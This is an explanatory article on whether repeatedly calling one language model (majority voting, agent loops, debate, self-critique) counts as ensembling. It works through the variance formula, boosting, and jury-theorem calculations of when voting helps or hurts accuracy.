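# Is calling one language model repeatedly a form of ensembling, and does it help with harder multi-step problems?

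## What are multi-call workflows, and what is an ensemble?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Sampling software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating until the output is complete. A call is one request that sends text to a model and returns one generated output.

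Much AI software calls one model many times for a single job. A coding assistant may make dozens of calls to fix one bug. Some researchers describe repeated calling as ensembling, a machine learning term used since at least the 1990s for groups of predictors that vote or average. The mathematics of such groups is well understood, and it includes a condition that repeated calls to one model may or may not meet.

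### Samples and temperature

Sampling software picks each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The model gives each candidate token a score z, and the software draws that token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so one different pick near the start can lead to a quite different answer. A sample is one output drawn at random from the outputs the model could give to a prompt.

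A model therefore has a probability of answering a question correctly, rather than a single fixed answer, and that probability varies from question to question. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured it for four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters believe of one another, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each temperature. Nearly every question followed one of two curves: either the model always succeeded at temperature zero and got worse as the randomness rose, or it always failed at zero, improved up to some best temperature and then declined. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory every sample is identical and drawing more of them cannot correct a wrong answer.

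In practice, results vary somewhat even at temperature zero, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns on its reference page for the setting, Anthropic's *Method*. The likely cause is rounding in the arithmetic of graphics processors. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), which used a model to grade other responses, got some benefit even from this variation. Combining eight calls at temperature zero raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. At temperature 1.0 the gain was about twice as large, from 71.7% to 81.5%. Developers cannot always choose the temperature, though. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026).

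### What a call reads, and what it can do

The context of a call is all the text the model reads before it produces output, including instructions, documents and earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts a context of up to a million tokens. An ordinary call does not change the model, so to continue a conversation, the surrounding program must resend the earlier messages with each call.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, which can be very long, before they answer. The rest of the output depends partly on that reasoning, but it all happens inside one call, and the model receives no new facts from outside while reasoning. A one-shot answer is the output of a single call with no tools and no later revision, whether or not it contains reasoning.

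Suppose a programmer's file, auth.ts, fails some of its automatic tests. For a one-shot answer, the programmer pastes the file into a prompt and asks for a fix. The model is called once and returns a revised file. If the cause of the failure is in the test file, which the programmer did not paste, the fix is a guess. Nobody has run the tests on the revised file, so the programmer can't easily tell whether the fix works.

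A tool is an operation, such as a web search, a shell command or a file edit, that outside software carries out when the model requests it. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model never runs anything itself. It writes a structured request, the software runs the operation, and a new call receives the original messages, the request and the result. An agent loop repeats this cycle until the model stops, with the model picking each new action after receiving the result of the last one.

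Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* walks through the auth.ts task in four turns, each a new call to the model. In the first, the model requests a test run, which reports three failures. In the second, it requests to read auth.ts and its test file. In the third, with both files and the failure messages in its context, it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. In the fourth, it requests no tool and reports that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends. A cap of two rounds of tool use would have stopped the loop before the edit.

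Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same cycle as three equations:

- action = π(history)
- observation = E(action)
- new history = f(history, action, observation)

Here π is the rule for choosing an action, which the language model supplies. E is the environment, meaning the files and programs that respond to the action and produce the observation. The function f appends the latest action and observation to the record. When the model proposes its edit in the third call, its input includes three failure messages that it did not write. Ten one-shot answers to the original prompt would have contained none of them. Many jobs don't need any of this. Anthropic lists summarization, translation and general-knowledge questions among those where tools add little.

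An agent loop is one kind of workflow. A workflow is a program that makes several calls and passes outputs between them, along a route fixed in advance or chosen as it runs. (Usage varies. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, "workflow" refers only to fixed routes, and "agent" refers to systems in which the model directs the process.) Many other workflows could handle the broken file. Five calls could each diagnose the bug from the same prompt, and the program could keep the most common diagnosis. One call could write a fix, a second could criticize it, and the two steps could repeat. If the bug touched a dozen files, a coordinating call could divide the repair among separate worker calls. All of these cost more than a single call, and Anthropic advises developers to add such complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome.

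### Ensembles in machine learning

An ensemble is a set of predictors that answer the same question, with a rule such as averaging or voting to combine their answers. A predictor is anything that turns an input into a guess, such as a program that labels emails as spam or not spam. *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2000) gives two conditions for a group of classifiers to beat its best member. The members must be accurate, meaning better than random guessing, and diverse, meaning that they make different errors on new cases. In the paper's example, three identical classifiers are all wrong on the same cases, so voting changes nothing. If their errors are uncorrelated, two may be right when the third is wrong, and the majority vote corrects the error.

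Most of the classic methods are ways to produce that diversity. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging, which trains the same kind of predictor many times, each time on a random resample of the training data, and then averages the outputs or takes a vote. Boosting builds its members one after another. *Ensemble Learning* (Dietterich, 2002) describes Freund and Schapire's version, AdaBoost, in which each new member concentrates on the examples that earlier members got wrong, and more accurate members get more weight in the final vote. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the input. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defines a random forest as a collection of decision trees that are each grown with their own independent random choices and each cast one vote. In the forests Breiman studied, each test could use only a few inputs picked at random.

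The gains from bagging can be large. On a simulated benchmark called waveform, a single tree misclassified 29.1% of cases, while a vote of 50 bagged trees misclassified 19.3%. But Breiman found that bagging depends on using an unstable method, such as trees, where a small change in the training data produces a noticeably different predictor. The nearest-neighbour method, which labels a case by looking up the most similar known cases, hardly changes from one resample to the next. Bagging such a stable method achieves little and can do slight harm.

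### How much averaging can remove

A short formula shows how far the differences between members matter. Let M predictors estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has variance s², which measures its scatter around its own mean, and each pair of estimates has correlation ρ. At ρ = 0, one member's deviation carries no hint of another's; at ρ = 1 they all deviate together. The variance of the sum contains M terms of size s², one per member, and M(M − 1) terms of size ρs², one per ordered pair. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

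ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/M

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in the chapter *Random Forests* of their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, use this formula to explain why forests work. The second term shrinks as the group grows. The first does not contain M at all, so no number of extra members reduces it. With ten members the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average, M = 10 | Limit for very large M | Independent members that would do as well |
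|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 0.1s² = 0.1s² | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5s² + 0.05s² = 0.55s² | 0.5s² | about 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.95s² + 0.005s² = 0.955s² | 0.95s² | about 1.05 |

At a correlation of 0.95, averaging ten members lowers the variance only from s² to 0.955s², and adding ninety more lowers it only to 0.9505s². Correlations near both ends of the table occur in practice. Hastie and his co-authors put the typical correlation between bagged trees at 0.05 or lower, whereas *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports an average of 0.90 between different language models that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

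The formula applies to averages of numbers. Breiman proved that averaging predictors trained on fresh training sets cannot raise the expected squared error, but he also showed that a vote among poor classifiers can be less accurate than the individual classifiers.

Averaging also reduces only scatter, or variance. If ten kitchen scales each read 20 grams heavy, give or take 5, their average will still be about 20 grams heavy. Statisticians call this constant error bias. In bagging and random forests, the same random procedure produces every member, so the average has exactly the bias of a single member. Hastie and his co-authors therefore write that "the only hope of improvement is through variance reduction". Boosting can also reduce bias, because it builds later members to correct the errors of earlier ones.

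Separate training data does not fully remove shared error either. O'Connell (2026) proved, under minimal conditions, that some shared variation remains in a random forest however many trees it contains. Part of it comes from trees that reuse the same observations. The rest persists even when the trees share no data, because trees grown independently tend to learn similar rules.

### When the members are calls to one model

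The trees in a random forest differ because each is trained separately. Repeated calls to one language model all use the same trained model, so if the prompt is also the same, the calls can differ only in the random choice of tokens.

The remaining correlation depends on what is held fixed. The textbook chapter points out that two trees grown from the same fixed training set have zero covariance, because each uses fresh randomness; the ρ in the formula appears only when the training set also varies. Similarly, repeated calls on a single question are independent, like tosses of the same weighted coin. Over a whole test, however, they are correlated, because the model's chance of answering correctly varies between questions. If a model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, two samples will usually both be right on the first half and both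 be wrong on the second, and their correlation over the test is 0.64. Drawing more samples for a question in the second half gives a better estimate of the model's chance of answering it correctly but doesn't change that chance.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) examined a mathematical-olympiad competition for AI systems and found that the correlation between one model's attempts was already close to zero at temperature 1.0. Giving the attempts differently worded prompts lowered the score. A model can fail a particular problem nearly every time even when its attempts are independent in this sense.

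A workflow can also make calls differ by giving them different contexts, such as different instructions, another call's draft, or the output of a test run, as in the auth.ts loop. The calls then differ by more than random sampling, though they may no longer be answering the same question. Some researchers would not call either case an ensemble. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), applies the word to several different models used with equal status and classes systems with distinct roles as collaboration. The formula still leaves open what differs between the members, apart from random sampling, when they are all calls to one model.

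## Which workflows are ensembles, and which are not?

A workflow is an ensemble if its calls all answer the same question, each call answers without reading the others' answers, and a fixed rule, such as a vote or an average, combines the answers. The variance formula shows why each condition matters. It describes the average of several estimates of one quantity, so it does not apply to calls that each repair a different file. A call that reads another call's answer may copy a mistake in it, which raises the correlation ρ. If a model reads all the candidates and writes the final answer, that answer comes from one more call, which can make its own errors.

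The no-reading test applies when the members answer, so boosting passes it even though its members train in sequence. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) contrasts boosting with random forests, whose trees can train in parallel without any interaction. Once trained, though, a boosted member receives only the new case as input, not the other members' predictions for it.

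Eight common designs fare as follows:

| Design | Same question? | No reading of other answers? | Fixed rule? | Ensemble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting: keep the most frequent of several samples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best-of-n: draw n samples and pick one | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the program picks | Sometimes |
| Debate: copies answer, read one another and revise | Yes | Only in the first round | Often a final vote | Only the first round |
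| Mixture-of-agents: later calls read earlier answers and write new ones | Yes | No | No, a model writes the final answer | No |
| Self-critique: draft, criticize, revise | No, the critic has a different job | No | No, the last draft stands | No |
| Planner with workers | No, each worker has its own subtask | No, workers depend on the plan | Usually not | No |
| Agent loop with tools | No, each call picks the next action | No | No | No |
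| Routing: choose one model per question | Only one model answers | Nothing to read | Nothing to combine | No |

Best-of-n is hard to place because the name covers several ways of picking an answer. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) lists a majority vote, a reward model (a separately trained model that scores each answer) and a language model that chooses among the answers. Best-of-n with a vote is majority voting, whereas a language model judge makes the choice in another call. A reward model falls in between because it applies the same scoring function to every answer but makes its own mistakes, which don't cancel out as the members' mistakes can. For auth.ts, a program could sample ten fixes and keep one that passes the tests. That rule is as fixed as a vote, but the gain would come from running the tests.

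Researchers disagree about whether routing is a form of ensembling. Chen and colleagues class it as "ensemble before inference" and liken it to a form of voting. *RouterEval* (2025) defines an ensemble more narrowly, as a system that runs all the candidate models and combines their outputs, whereas a router assigns the task to particular candidates in advance to save computation. The narrower definition fits the mathematics of ensembling better, because there is nothing to average when only one answer is produced.

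### More samples, more thinking, more agents

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sorts workflows by which calls read which outputs. The basic unit is a thread, a sequence of calls in which each call reads only the task and that thread's own earlier outputs. There are three classes:

- **More samples:** several threads of one call each run independently, and a fixed rule that is not itself a model, such as a majority vote, combines their answers.
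- **More thinking:** a single long thread continues, with later calls reading its own earlier outputs. Extended reasoning belongs here, and so does revising a draft within one context.
- **More agents:** at least one call reads the output of another thread. Debate, mixture-of-agents and systems with a coordinating agent belong here.

Only "more samples" is plainly an ensemble. A single thread has just one member, and "more agents" fails the no-reading test by definition, because the agents read each other's output. PACE checks whether communication between agents adds anything that extra samples would not, and the classes separate these two sources of gain.

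A program that draws five answers and counts votes belongs to "more samples". If it instead sends the five answers to one more call and asks for a final answer, it is the smallest kind of "more agents" workflow. *Dipper* (Lau, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tried both on competition mathematics, with five answers from a small model under five different prompts. Voting scored 56.6% and the extra call scored 64.9%. *Dipper* calls both versions ensembles, but the extra call could read the reasoning as well as the final answers, so it could prefer a well-argued minority answer, which a vote never does. The advantage of the extra call depends on how good its model is.

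Whether a system counts as "more agents" also depends on what each call can read, even if the call doesn't use it. A debate in which every agent ignores the others and keeps its first answer still belongs to the communicating class, although its final vote gives the same result as a vote taken before the debate began.

### Votes over whole runs

Many practical systems mix the classes. Suppose a program runs the auth.ts agent loop five times, each on its own copy of the files, and keeps the most common diagnosis. The five runs form an ensemble because they answer the same question, no run uses another's output, and a vote combines their answers. The calls within each run do not form an ensemble, because each call depends on the one before. PACE puts such a system in the non-communicating group, along with votes among different models.

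Voting only works when the outputs being compared can match. Diagnoses can, but two correct repairs may differ in every line. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting over a language model's reasoning in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They limit the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers, but suggest that it could extend to free text given a good measure of whether two outputs agree.

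The same calls can also pass or fail the tests depending on how the program arranges them. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024) paired an answering model with a critic and compared three arrangements:

- Run the cycle of answer, critique and revision several times independently, then vote over the revised answers.
- Run one long chain of critiques and revisions, then vote over every answer along the chain.
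- Run the same long chain and keep only the last answer.

Running independent cycles and then voting on their answers makes an ensemble of whole cycles. Voting on the successive answers in one chain follows a fixed rule, but each answer builds on earlier ones, so a mistake in the first draft can get several votes. With few cycles, independent cycles did better than voting along the chain. According to the paper, keeping only the last answer had a further weakness because revisions occasionally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

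### Can one model supply several members?

The vote passes all three tests. Members of a classical ensemble can share their design and all their training data, which weakens the objection some researchers would still raise that one model cannot be an ensemble. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) describes a common recipe for neural-network ensembles, which is to train the same architecture several times with different random seeds and let the resulting models vote. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator used to set a network's initial parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

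Ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds outperform those built by bagging. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) trained groups of four or five image classifiers and found that different seeds alone gave higher accuracy than training each member on a random resample. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found that bagging hurt. A resample the same size as the training set contains only about 63% of its distinct examples, so each member learns from less data, and neural networks can reach different solutions from different starting points without resampling. A supporter of the wide use of "ensemble" can argue that if random numbers are enough to make separate members in training, they should also be enough when they choose tokens.

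There is also a precedent for ensembles whose members share parameters. Dropout switches off a random part of a network on each pass, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention an interpretation of it as an average over many networks with shared parameters.

The broad sense of "ensemble" is well established in work on language models. Wang and colleagues describe their method as "more like a 'self-ensemble'", Lau and colleagues use the same term for repeated sampling, and Komiyama and colleagues put "Test-Time LLM Ensembling" in their subtitle. The 2023 survey *Igniting Language Intelligence* describes "rationale-augmented ensembles" built from one model by sampling several outputs, reordering the worked examples in the prompt, or sampling new explanations for those examples. In the work it surveys, sampling the reasoning in the output helped most, regardless of how the prompt varied.

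Some researchers distinguish an ensemble's members by their prompts. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) argues that different prompts to one model can bring out complementary strengths. The gain from varying prompts can be small. In a test by Lau and colleagues, seven samples with no special prompt scored 55.8% after a vote, seven samples under a single reasoning prompt averaged 56.6%, and one sample under each of seven prompts scored 57.3%. Varied prompts can also hurt, as they did in *Model Capability Dominates*.

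The first argument against calling repeated sampling an ensemble is that it uses only one model. Wang and colleagues contrast it with a typical ensemble, in which someone trains multiple models and combines their outputs. Two networks trained from different seeds end up with different parameters, so one can be reliably right on a question that the other reliably gets wrong. This can't happen with two samples from the same model and prompt, because they have the same chance of being right on any given question.

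Their mathematics also supports a reading in which there is only one predictor. Let r be a piece of written reasoning and a the final answer. The model's total probability of giving answer a to question q is

P(a | q) = Σ P(r, a | q), summed over every possible r.

Nobody can list every possible r, so the method samples some and counts how often each answer appears. The most frequent answer is an estimate of the model's most probable answer. Komiyama and his co-authors describe a model that answers 42 with probability 70% and 105 with probability 30%. As the number of samples grows, the vote becomes more certain to pick 42, even if the correct answer is 105.

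Convergence alone doesn't rule out repeated sampling as an ensemble, because a random forest grown on one training set also converges on a fixed prediction as the number of trees increases. The objection is better read as being about how much the members can differ, which the formula already accounts for through ρ. Voting over one model's answers is an ensemble, but its members share every systematic error.

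Sequential calls are another matter. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes parallel sampling as

y* = φ(y₁, y₂, …, y_N),

where the y's are independent answers and φ is the rule that combines them. In sequential sampling, the model generates each new answer after reading earlier ones, either the full history or only the latest attempt. The calls form a composition, in which the output of one becomes part of the input to the next. Adding calls to such a chain does not shrink any term in the variance formula, and an early mistake can pass through every later step. Equally, a later step can correct an early mistake, which no amount of averaging can do when the mistake is systematic. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, voting did better than sequential revision for all three models that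 the paper tested.

### Self-critique and boosting

Boosting is the classical ensemble method that most resembles self-critique, because both work on earlier mistakes. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, then repeatedly give feedback on its latest draft and revise it, with no additional training. Across seven tasks, the results improved by about 20 percentage points on average over a single call to the same model.

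AdaBoost, as Schapire (2002) sets it out in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, does something more specific. For a task with two possible labels, it works like this:

1. Start with m training examples whose correct labels are known, and give each a weight of 1/m.
2. Train a simple classifier on the weighted examples and measure its weighted error ε, the share of the total weight that falls on the examples it gets wrong.
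3. Give the classifier a voting strength α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and of each correct one by e^(−α), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, and classify new cases by a weighted vote of all the classifiers.

Suppose there are ten examples and the first classifier gets three wrong. Then ε is 0.3 and α is about 0.42. After rescaling, the weight of each misclassified example rises from 0.1 to about 0.167, so together the three have half the total weight. If the next classifier repeated the first one's answers, it would do no better than chance on these weights.

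With this procedure, the final vote's error on the training examples is guaranteed to be at most the product, over all rounds, of 2√(ε(1 − ε)), where ε is the weighted error of that round's classifier. If every classifier has a weighted error of 30%, each round multiplies the bound by 0.917, and after 50 rounds the training error is at most 1.3%.

Self-critique lacks most of what the guarantee requires. It has no labels, so the critic's judgment that a draft contains a mistake may itself be wrong. *AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work in which self-correction without outside feedback was unreliable and sometimes changed correct answers. Self-critique also usually works on one question at a time, so there is no set of examples to reweight. Finally, the last draft replaces the earlier ones, whereas in boosting the earlier classifiers keep their votes and can outvote a poor later one.

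A workflow can be an ensemble even if one model makes all the calls. Manikandan, Jiang and Kolter (2023), in *Language models are weak learners*, built a true AdaBoost ensemble from a single version of GPT-3 without changing its parameters. They turned rows of tabular data into short descriptions with their correct labels, drew a subset that favoured the heavily weighted rows, and asked the model to summarize it. They then used the summary as a prompt for classifying other rows. A program measured the summary's weighted error against the labels and rejected any summary that did no better than chance. It then raised the weights of the misclassified rows and requested a new summary from the reweighted data. The final classification was a weighted vote of the predictions from all the accepted summaries. Across 18 datasets, this generally beat using the single best summary, and on some small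 datasets it beat conventional boosted trees.

Every member of that ensemble is the same model with a different prompt, but labelled data determines how the prompts differ. *LLMBoost* (2025) applies boosting to a sequence of language models, where each successor adds a correction for the error left by earlier models. Its proof that error falls assumes that each correction is accurate enough to be useful. The equivalent assumption for self-critique would be that the model is better at finding its mistakes than at avoiding them, and repeating the call doesn't ensure that.

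### One conversation in place of many agents

Debates and planner-worker systems fail the tests for an ensemble, but developers often describe them as teams of models. Most of these systems are homogeneous workflows, in which every agent is the same model with different instructions and perhaps different tools. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) examines whether a single agent could do the same work by playing each role in turn within one conversation.

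They state a proposition. Suppose a workflow runs for several steps. At each step, a routing rule picks an agent, and the shared model reads that agent's instructions together with the history so far and writes a message. A tool may then run and add its result to the history. A single-agent simulator keeps one conversation and switches to the chosen agent's instructions at each step. The simulator produces transcripts with the same probability distribution as the original workflow, under three conditions:

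- The tools are deterministic, so the same request always has the same effect. A live web search could violate this.
- The routing rule depends only on the visible history and the tool outputs. An agent with a private memory that influenced the route could violate this.
- The model generates text deterministically, for example by always taking the most probable token, or else both versions use the same random numbers.

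The proof goes step by step. Both versions start from the same task. If their histories match up to some step, the routing rule picks the same agent in both. The model then receives the same instructions and the same history, so its message follows the same distribution, and the tool returns the same result. The histories therefore match after that step as well, and so on to the end. (The condition on randomness is stricter than this argument needs. Two versions that sample independently from the same distribution at every step also produce the same distribution of transcripts.)

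One conversation can also require less computation. A model server can use a KV cache to store its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. Suppose three agents in turn read 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, with each text extending the last. A shared cache reduces the number of input tokens the server processes from 4,500 to 2,000.

Xu and colleagues tested two sets of workflows. AFlow, an existing system, searches automatically for a good workflow for each task. OneFlow, their own system, searches with cost in mind. One model proposes changes to a workflow, a second revises them to save money, and a search procedure scores each candidate by its performance minus a penalty for cost. It tends to find workflows with fewer agents and longer instructions. GPT-4o mini carried out the workflows at temperature zero. Scores are percentages, with the cost of each benchmark run in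 brackets:

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 90.1 ($0.20) | 91.1 ($0.20) | 91.6 ($0.03) | 92.1 ($0.02) |
| MBPP (coding) | 78.8 ($0.39) | 78.8 ($0.28) | 81.1 ($0.07) | 81.4 ($0.06) |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 ($1.13) | 92.9 ($0.70) | 93.0 ($0.62) | 93.3 ($0.39) |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 ($2.34) | 53.8 ($2.04) | 53.4 ($0.82) | 54.1 ($0.68) |
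| HotpotQA (question answering) | 72.1 ($1.44) | 68.4 ($0.53) | 73.5 ($0.28) | 73.5 ($0.28) |
| DROP (question answering) | 83.1 ($0.77) | 81.1 ($0.35) | 81.1 ($0.32) | 81.7 ($0.28) |

OneFlow's workflows scored no worse when one agent ran them. AFlow's scored lower on four of the six benchmarks, by as much as 3.7 points on HotpotQA, so the paper's claim that single-agent execution "matches or slightly exceeds" the original is too generous for AFlow. Moving to one conversation cut the total cost across the six benchmarks by about 35% for AFlow and about 20% for OneFlow. Better workflow design saved more, since OneFlow's workflows cost about a third as much as AFlow's even with separate agents. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which the model uses tools to plan trips, one agent matched the success rate of both original workflows at lower cost.

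The savings for GPT-4o mini are estimates. Xu and colleagues couldn't control the commercial model's cache, so they calculated what the runs would have cost with ideal reuse. They measured speed directly on Qwen-3 8B, a small model they could run themselves, and the advantage mostly disappeared. On HumanEval, switching from separate calls to one conversation cut AFlow's time per problem from about 55 seconds to 54 but raised OneFlow's from 4.3 to 4.8. Accuracy held up, and AFlow's rose from 86.8% to 90.5%.

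The experiments also departed from the proposition, whose proof assumes that the model reads the same text in both versions. The single agent instead kept everything that earlier roles had written. With AFlow on Qwen-3 8B, the average input grew from 2,302 tokens to 3,269. The extra context may help, as the authors suggest for OneFlow, or distract the model. It would be a particular problem in any workflow that contains a vote. If one growing conversation generates all the samples, the model reads the first sample before writing the second, and the ensemble becomes a chain. To preserve the vote, the simulator would have to hide the earlier samples from the model each time it generates a new one.

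Running a workflow through a single agent still differs from asking for a one-shot answer, because the agent makes all the calls, follows the same division of the task and uses the same tools. On MBPP, a one-shot answer scored 72.6%, well below any of the workflows. But the single agent's results undercut the idea that a homogeneous workflow combines several models. A "planner" and a "critic" built on the same model are two sets of instructions, and a program can move them into one conversation with little or no loss of performance in most of these tests. Adding another such agent gives the system more computation and a different context, but no knowledge or skill from a second model. The proposition does not extend to workflows that use different models, because one model cannot reproduce another's outputs just by reading its instructions.

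## How much can voting over one model's answers gain?

Suppose a program asks a model whether the bug behind the failing tests is in auth.ts or in its test file, and keeps the answer that most samples give. There are only two possible answers, and each sample has the same probability q of being right. With three samples, the vote is right if all three are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). The sum is

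3q² − 2q³

Three-vote accuracy is 97.2% at q = 0.9, 64.8% at q = 0.6 and 21.6% at q = 0.3. The change from a single call is q(1 − q)(2q − 1), which is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below. The gain peaks at 9.6 percentage points, when q is about 0.79. A fourth sample does not improve accuracy if the program breaks ties at random. Liu (2026) proves in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that, under this rule, an even number of votes has the same accuracy as the odd number just below it.

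More samples strengthen this effect. As their number grows, the share of right answers among them approaches q, so the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty if q is above one half and zero if q is below it. Voting can only move the result towards the model's most frequent answer.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the underlying result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the jury grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists these two conditions among the original assumptions, along with two options, one vote per juror and equally competent jurors.

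Repeated calls on a single question are independent and equally likely to be correct, so the only condition of Condorcet's jury theorem that can fail is that each call is right more than half the time. If q, the probability that a call is correct, is below one half, adding calls makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

Over a whole test, independence fails too. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) calculates the cost when q varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Let p be the average accuracy of one vote and ρ the correlation between two votes on the same question. Three-vote accuracy then falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ at ρ = 0 to p at ρ = 1. For p = 0.7, it is 78.4% at zero correlation, 74.5% at 0.2, 71.4% at 0.5 and 70% at 1. A correlation of 0.5 thus removes about five-sixths of the gain. (Panels of different models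 suffer from the same problem: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth about two independent voters.)

### A test with easy and hard questions

Take a test of 100 two-option questions. On 60 of them the model is right with probability 0.9, and on the other 40 with probability 0.3. One call scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66.0% on average. The middle row of this table shows what voting does to that score, and the other rows change the mix of questions:

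| Questions at q = 0.9 and q = 0.3 | One call | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes | Endless votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 78.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| 60 and 40 | 66.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% | 60.0% |
| 40 and 60 | 54.0% | 51.8% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 40.0% |

With 60 easier questions, three votes raise accuracy by one point, five votes return it to the single-call level, and more votes push it below that level. With only 40 easier questions, voting lowers accuracy from the start, even though a single call is right more than half the time on average. Condorcet's condition has to hold for each question, and an average above one half does not guarantee that.

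A formula in Liu (2026), *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, a companion paper, explains the rise and fall. Going from 2n + 1 calls to 2n + 3 changes the accuracy on one question by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q − 1),

where C counts the ways to choose n + 1 calls out of 2n + 1. Two extra calls can change the outcome only if the vote was one short of flipping, and the formula counts the flips to a right answer minus the flips to a wrong one. Going from one call to three adds 7.2 points on the easier questions and takes 8.4 points off the harder ones. Since there are more easier questions, the test score rises by about one point. Going from three to five adds only 1.9 points on the easier questions but takes off another 5.3 on the harder ones, so the score falls.

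The difference comes from the factor q(1 − q), which is 0.09 at q = 0.9 and 0.21 at q = 0.3. The smaller number shrinks faster as the power rises. Three votes already correct most of the errors on the easier questions, but on the harder questions, adding more votes continues to replace right answers with wrong ones.

Questions with q and 1 − q cancel exactly. For example, a question with q = 0.7 and another with q = 0.3 together yield one right answer on average, however many votes the program takes. The effect of voting therefore depends on the imbalance that remains after such questions cancel. Liu shows that with a suitable mix of questions, accuracy can change direction infinitely many times as votes are added, although the rises and falls together never exceed 50 percentage points.

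### Two calls per question

To predict whether voting will help, a developer would ideally know q for every question, but estimating q takes many samples. Liu shows that calling the model just twice per question, on a set of questions with known answers, narrows the possibilities.

Telling whether voting will help takes at least two calls per question. A model that scores 70% with one call might always get the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong, so voting would gain nothing. Or it might have a 70% chance of being right on every question (q = 0.7), so three votes would score 78.4%. A second call distinguishes these cases, because in the first case the two answers are always both right or both wrong.

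Let μ be the share of single answers that are right, and ν the share of questions on which both answers are right. These estimate the averages of q and q². The correlation between the two calls is

ρ = (ν − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ)).

The average three-vote accuracy is three times the average of q² minus twice the average of q³. Only the last average is unknown, and the other two limit how large or small it can be. The three-vote accuracy must therefore lie between

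ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν²/μ.

Liu proves that no narrower range holds for every mix of questions, and that the range is never wider than 12.5 points. In the 60-and-40 example, μ is 0.66, ν is 0.522 and ρ is about 0.39. The range is 63.4% to 74.0%, and the true value is 67.0%.

With two calls per question, three votes are guaranteed to beat one call, whatever the mix of questions, exactly when pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong. The 60-and-40 example fails this test because 27.6% of pairs have one right answer, which is less than twice the 20.2% that have both wrong. Voting still helps slightly in that example, but two calls per question aren't enough to show it.

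Liu tried the method on two yes-or-no tasks. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP, whether two questions are duplicates. Three small models answered 8,192 examples of each task five times, at three temperatures. Some of the 18 combinations were:

| Task, model and temperature | One call | Correlation between calls | Gain from three votes (points) | Gain from five votes (points) |
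|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B, 0.2 | 84.2% | 0.98 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| QNLI, Llama 3.1-8B, 0.2 | 80.7% | 0.88 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| QNLI, Llama 3.1-8B, 2.0 | 75.5% | 0.42 | +1.62 | +2.47 |
| QQP, Phi-4-mini, 0.2 | 70.6% | 0.95 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| QQP, Llama 3.1-8B, 0.2 | 65.3% | 0.87 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| QQP, Llama 3.1-8B, 2.0 | 60.2% | 0.23 | +1.73 | +2.57 |

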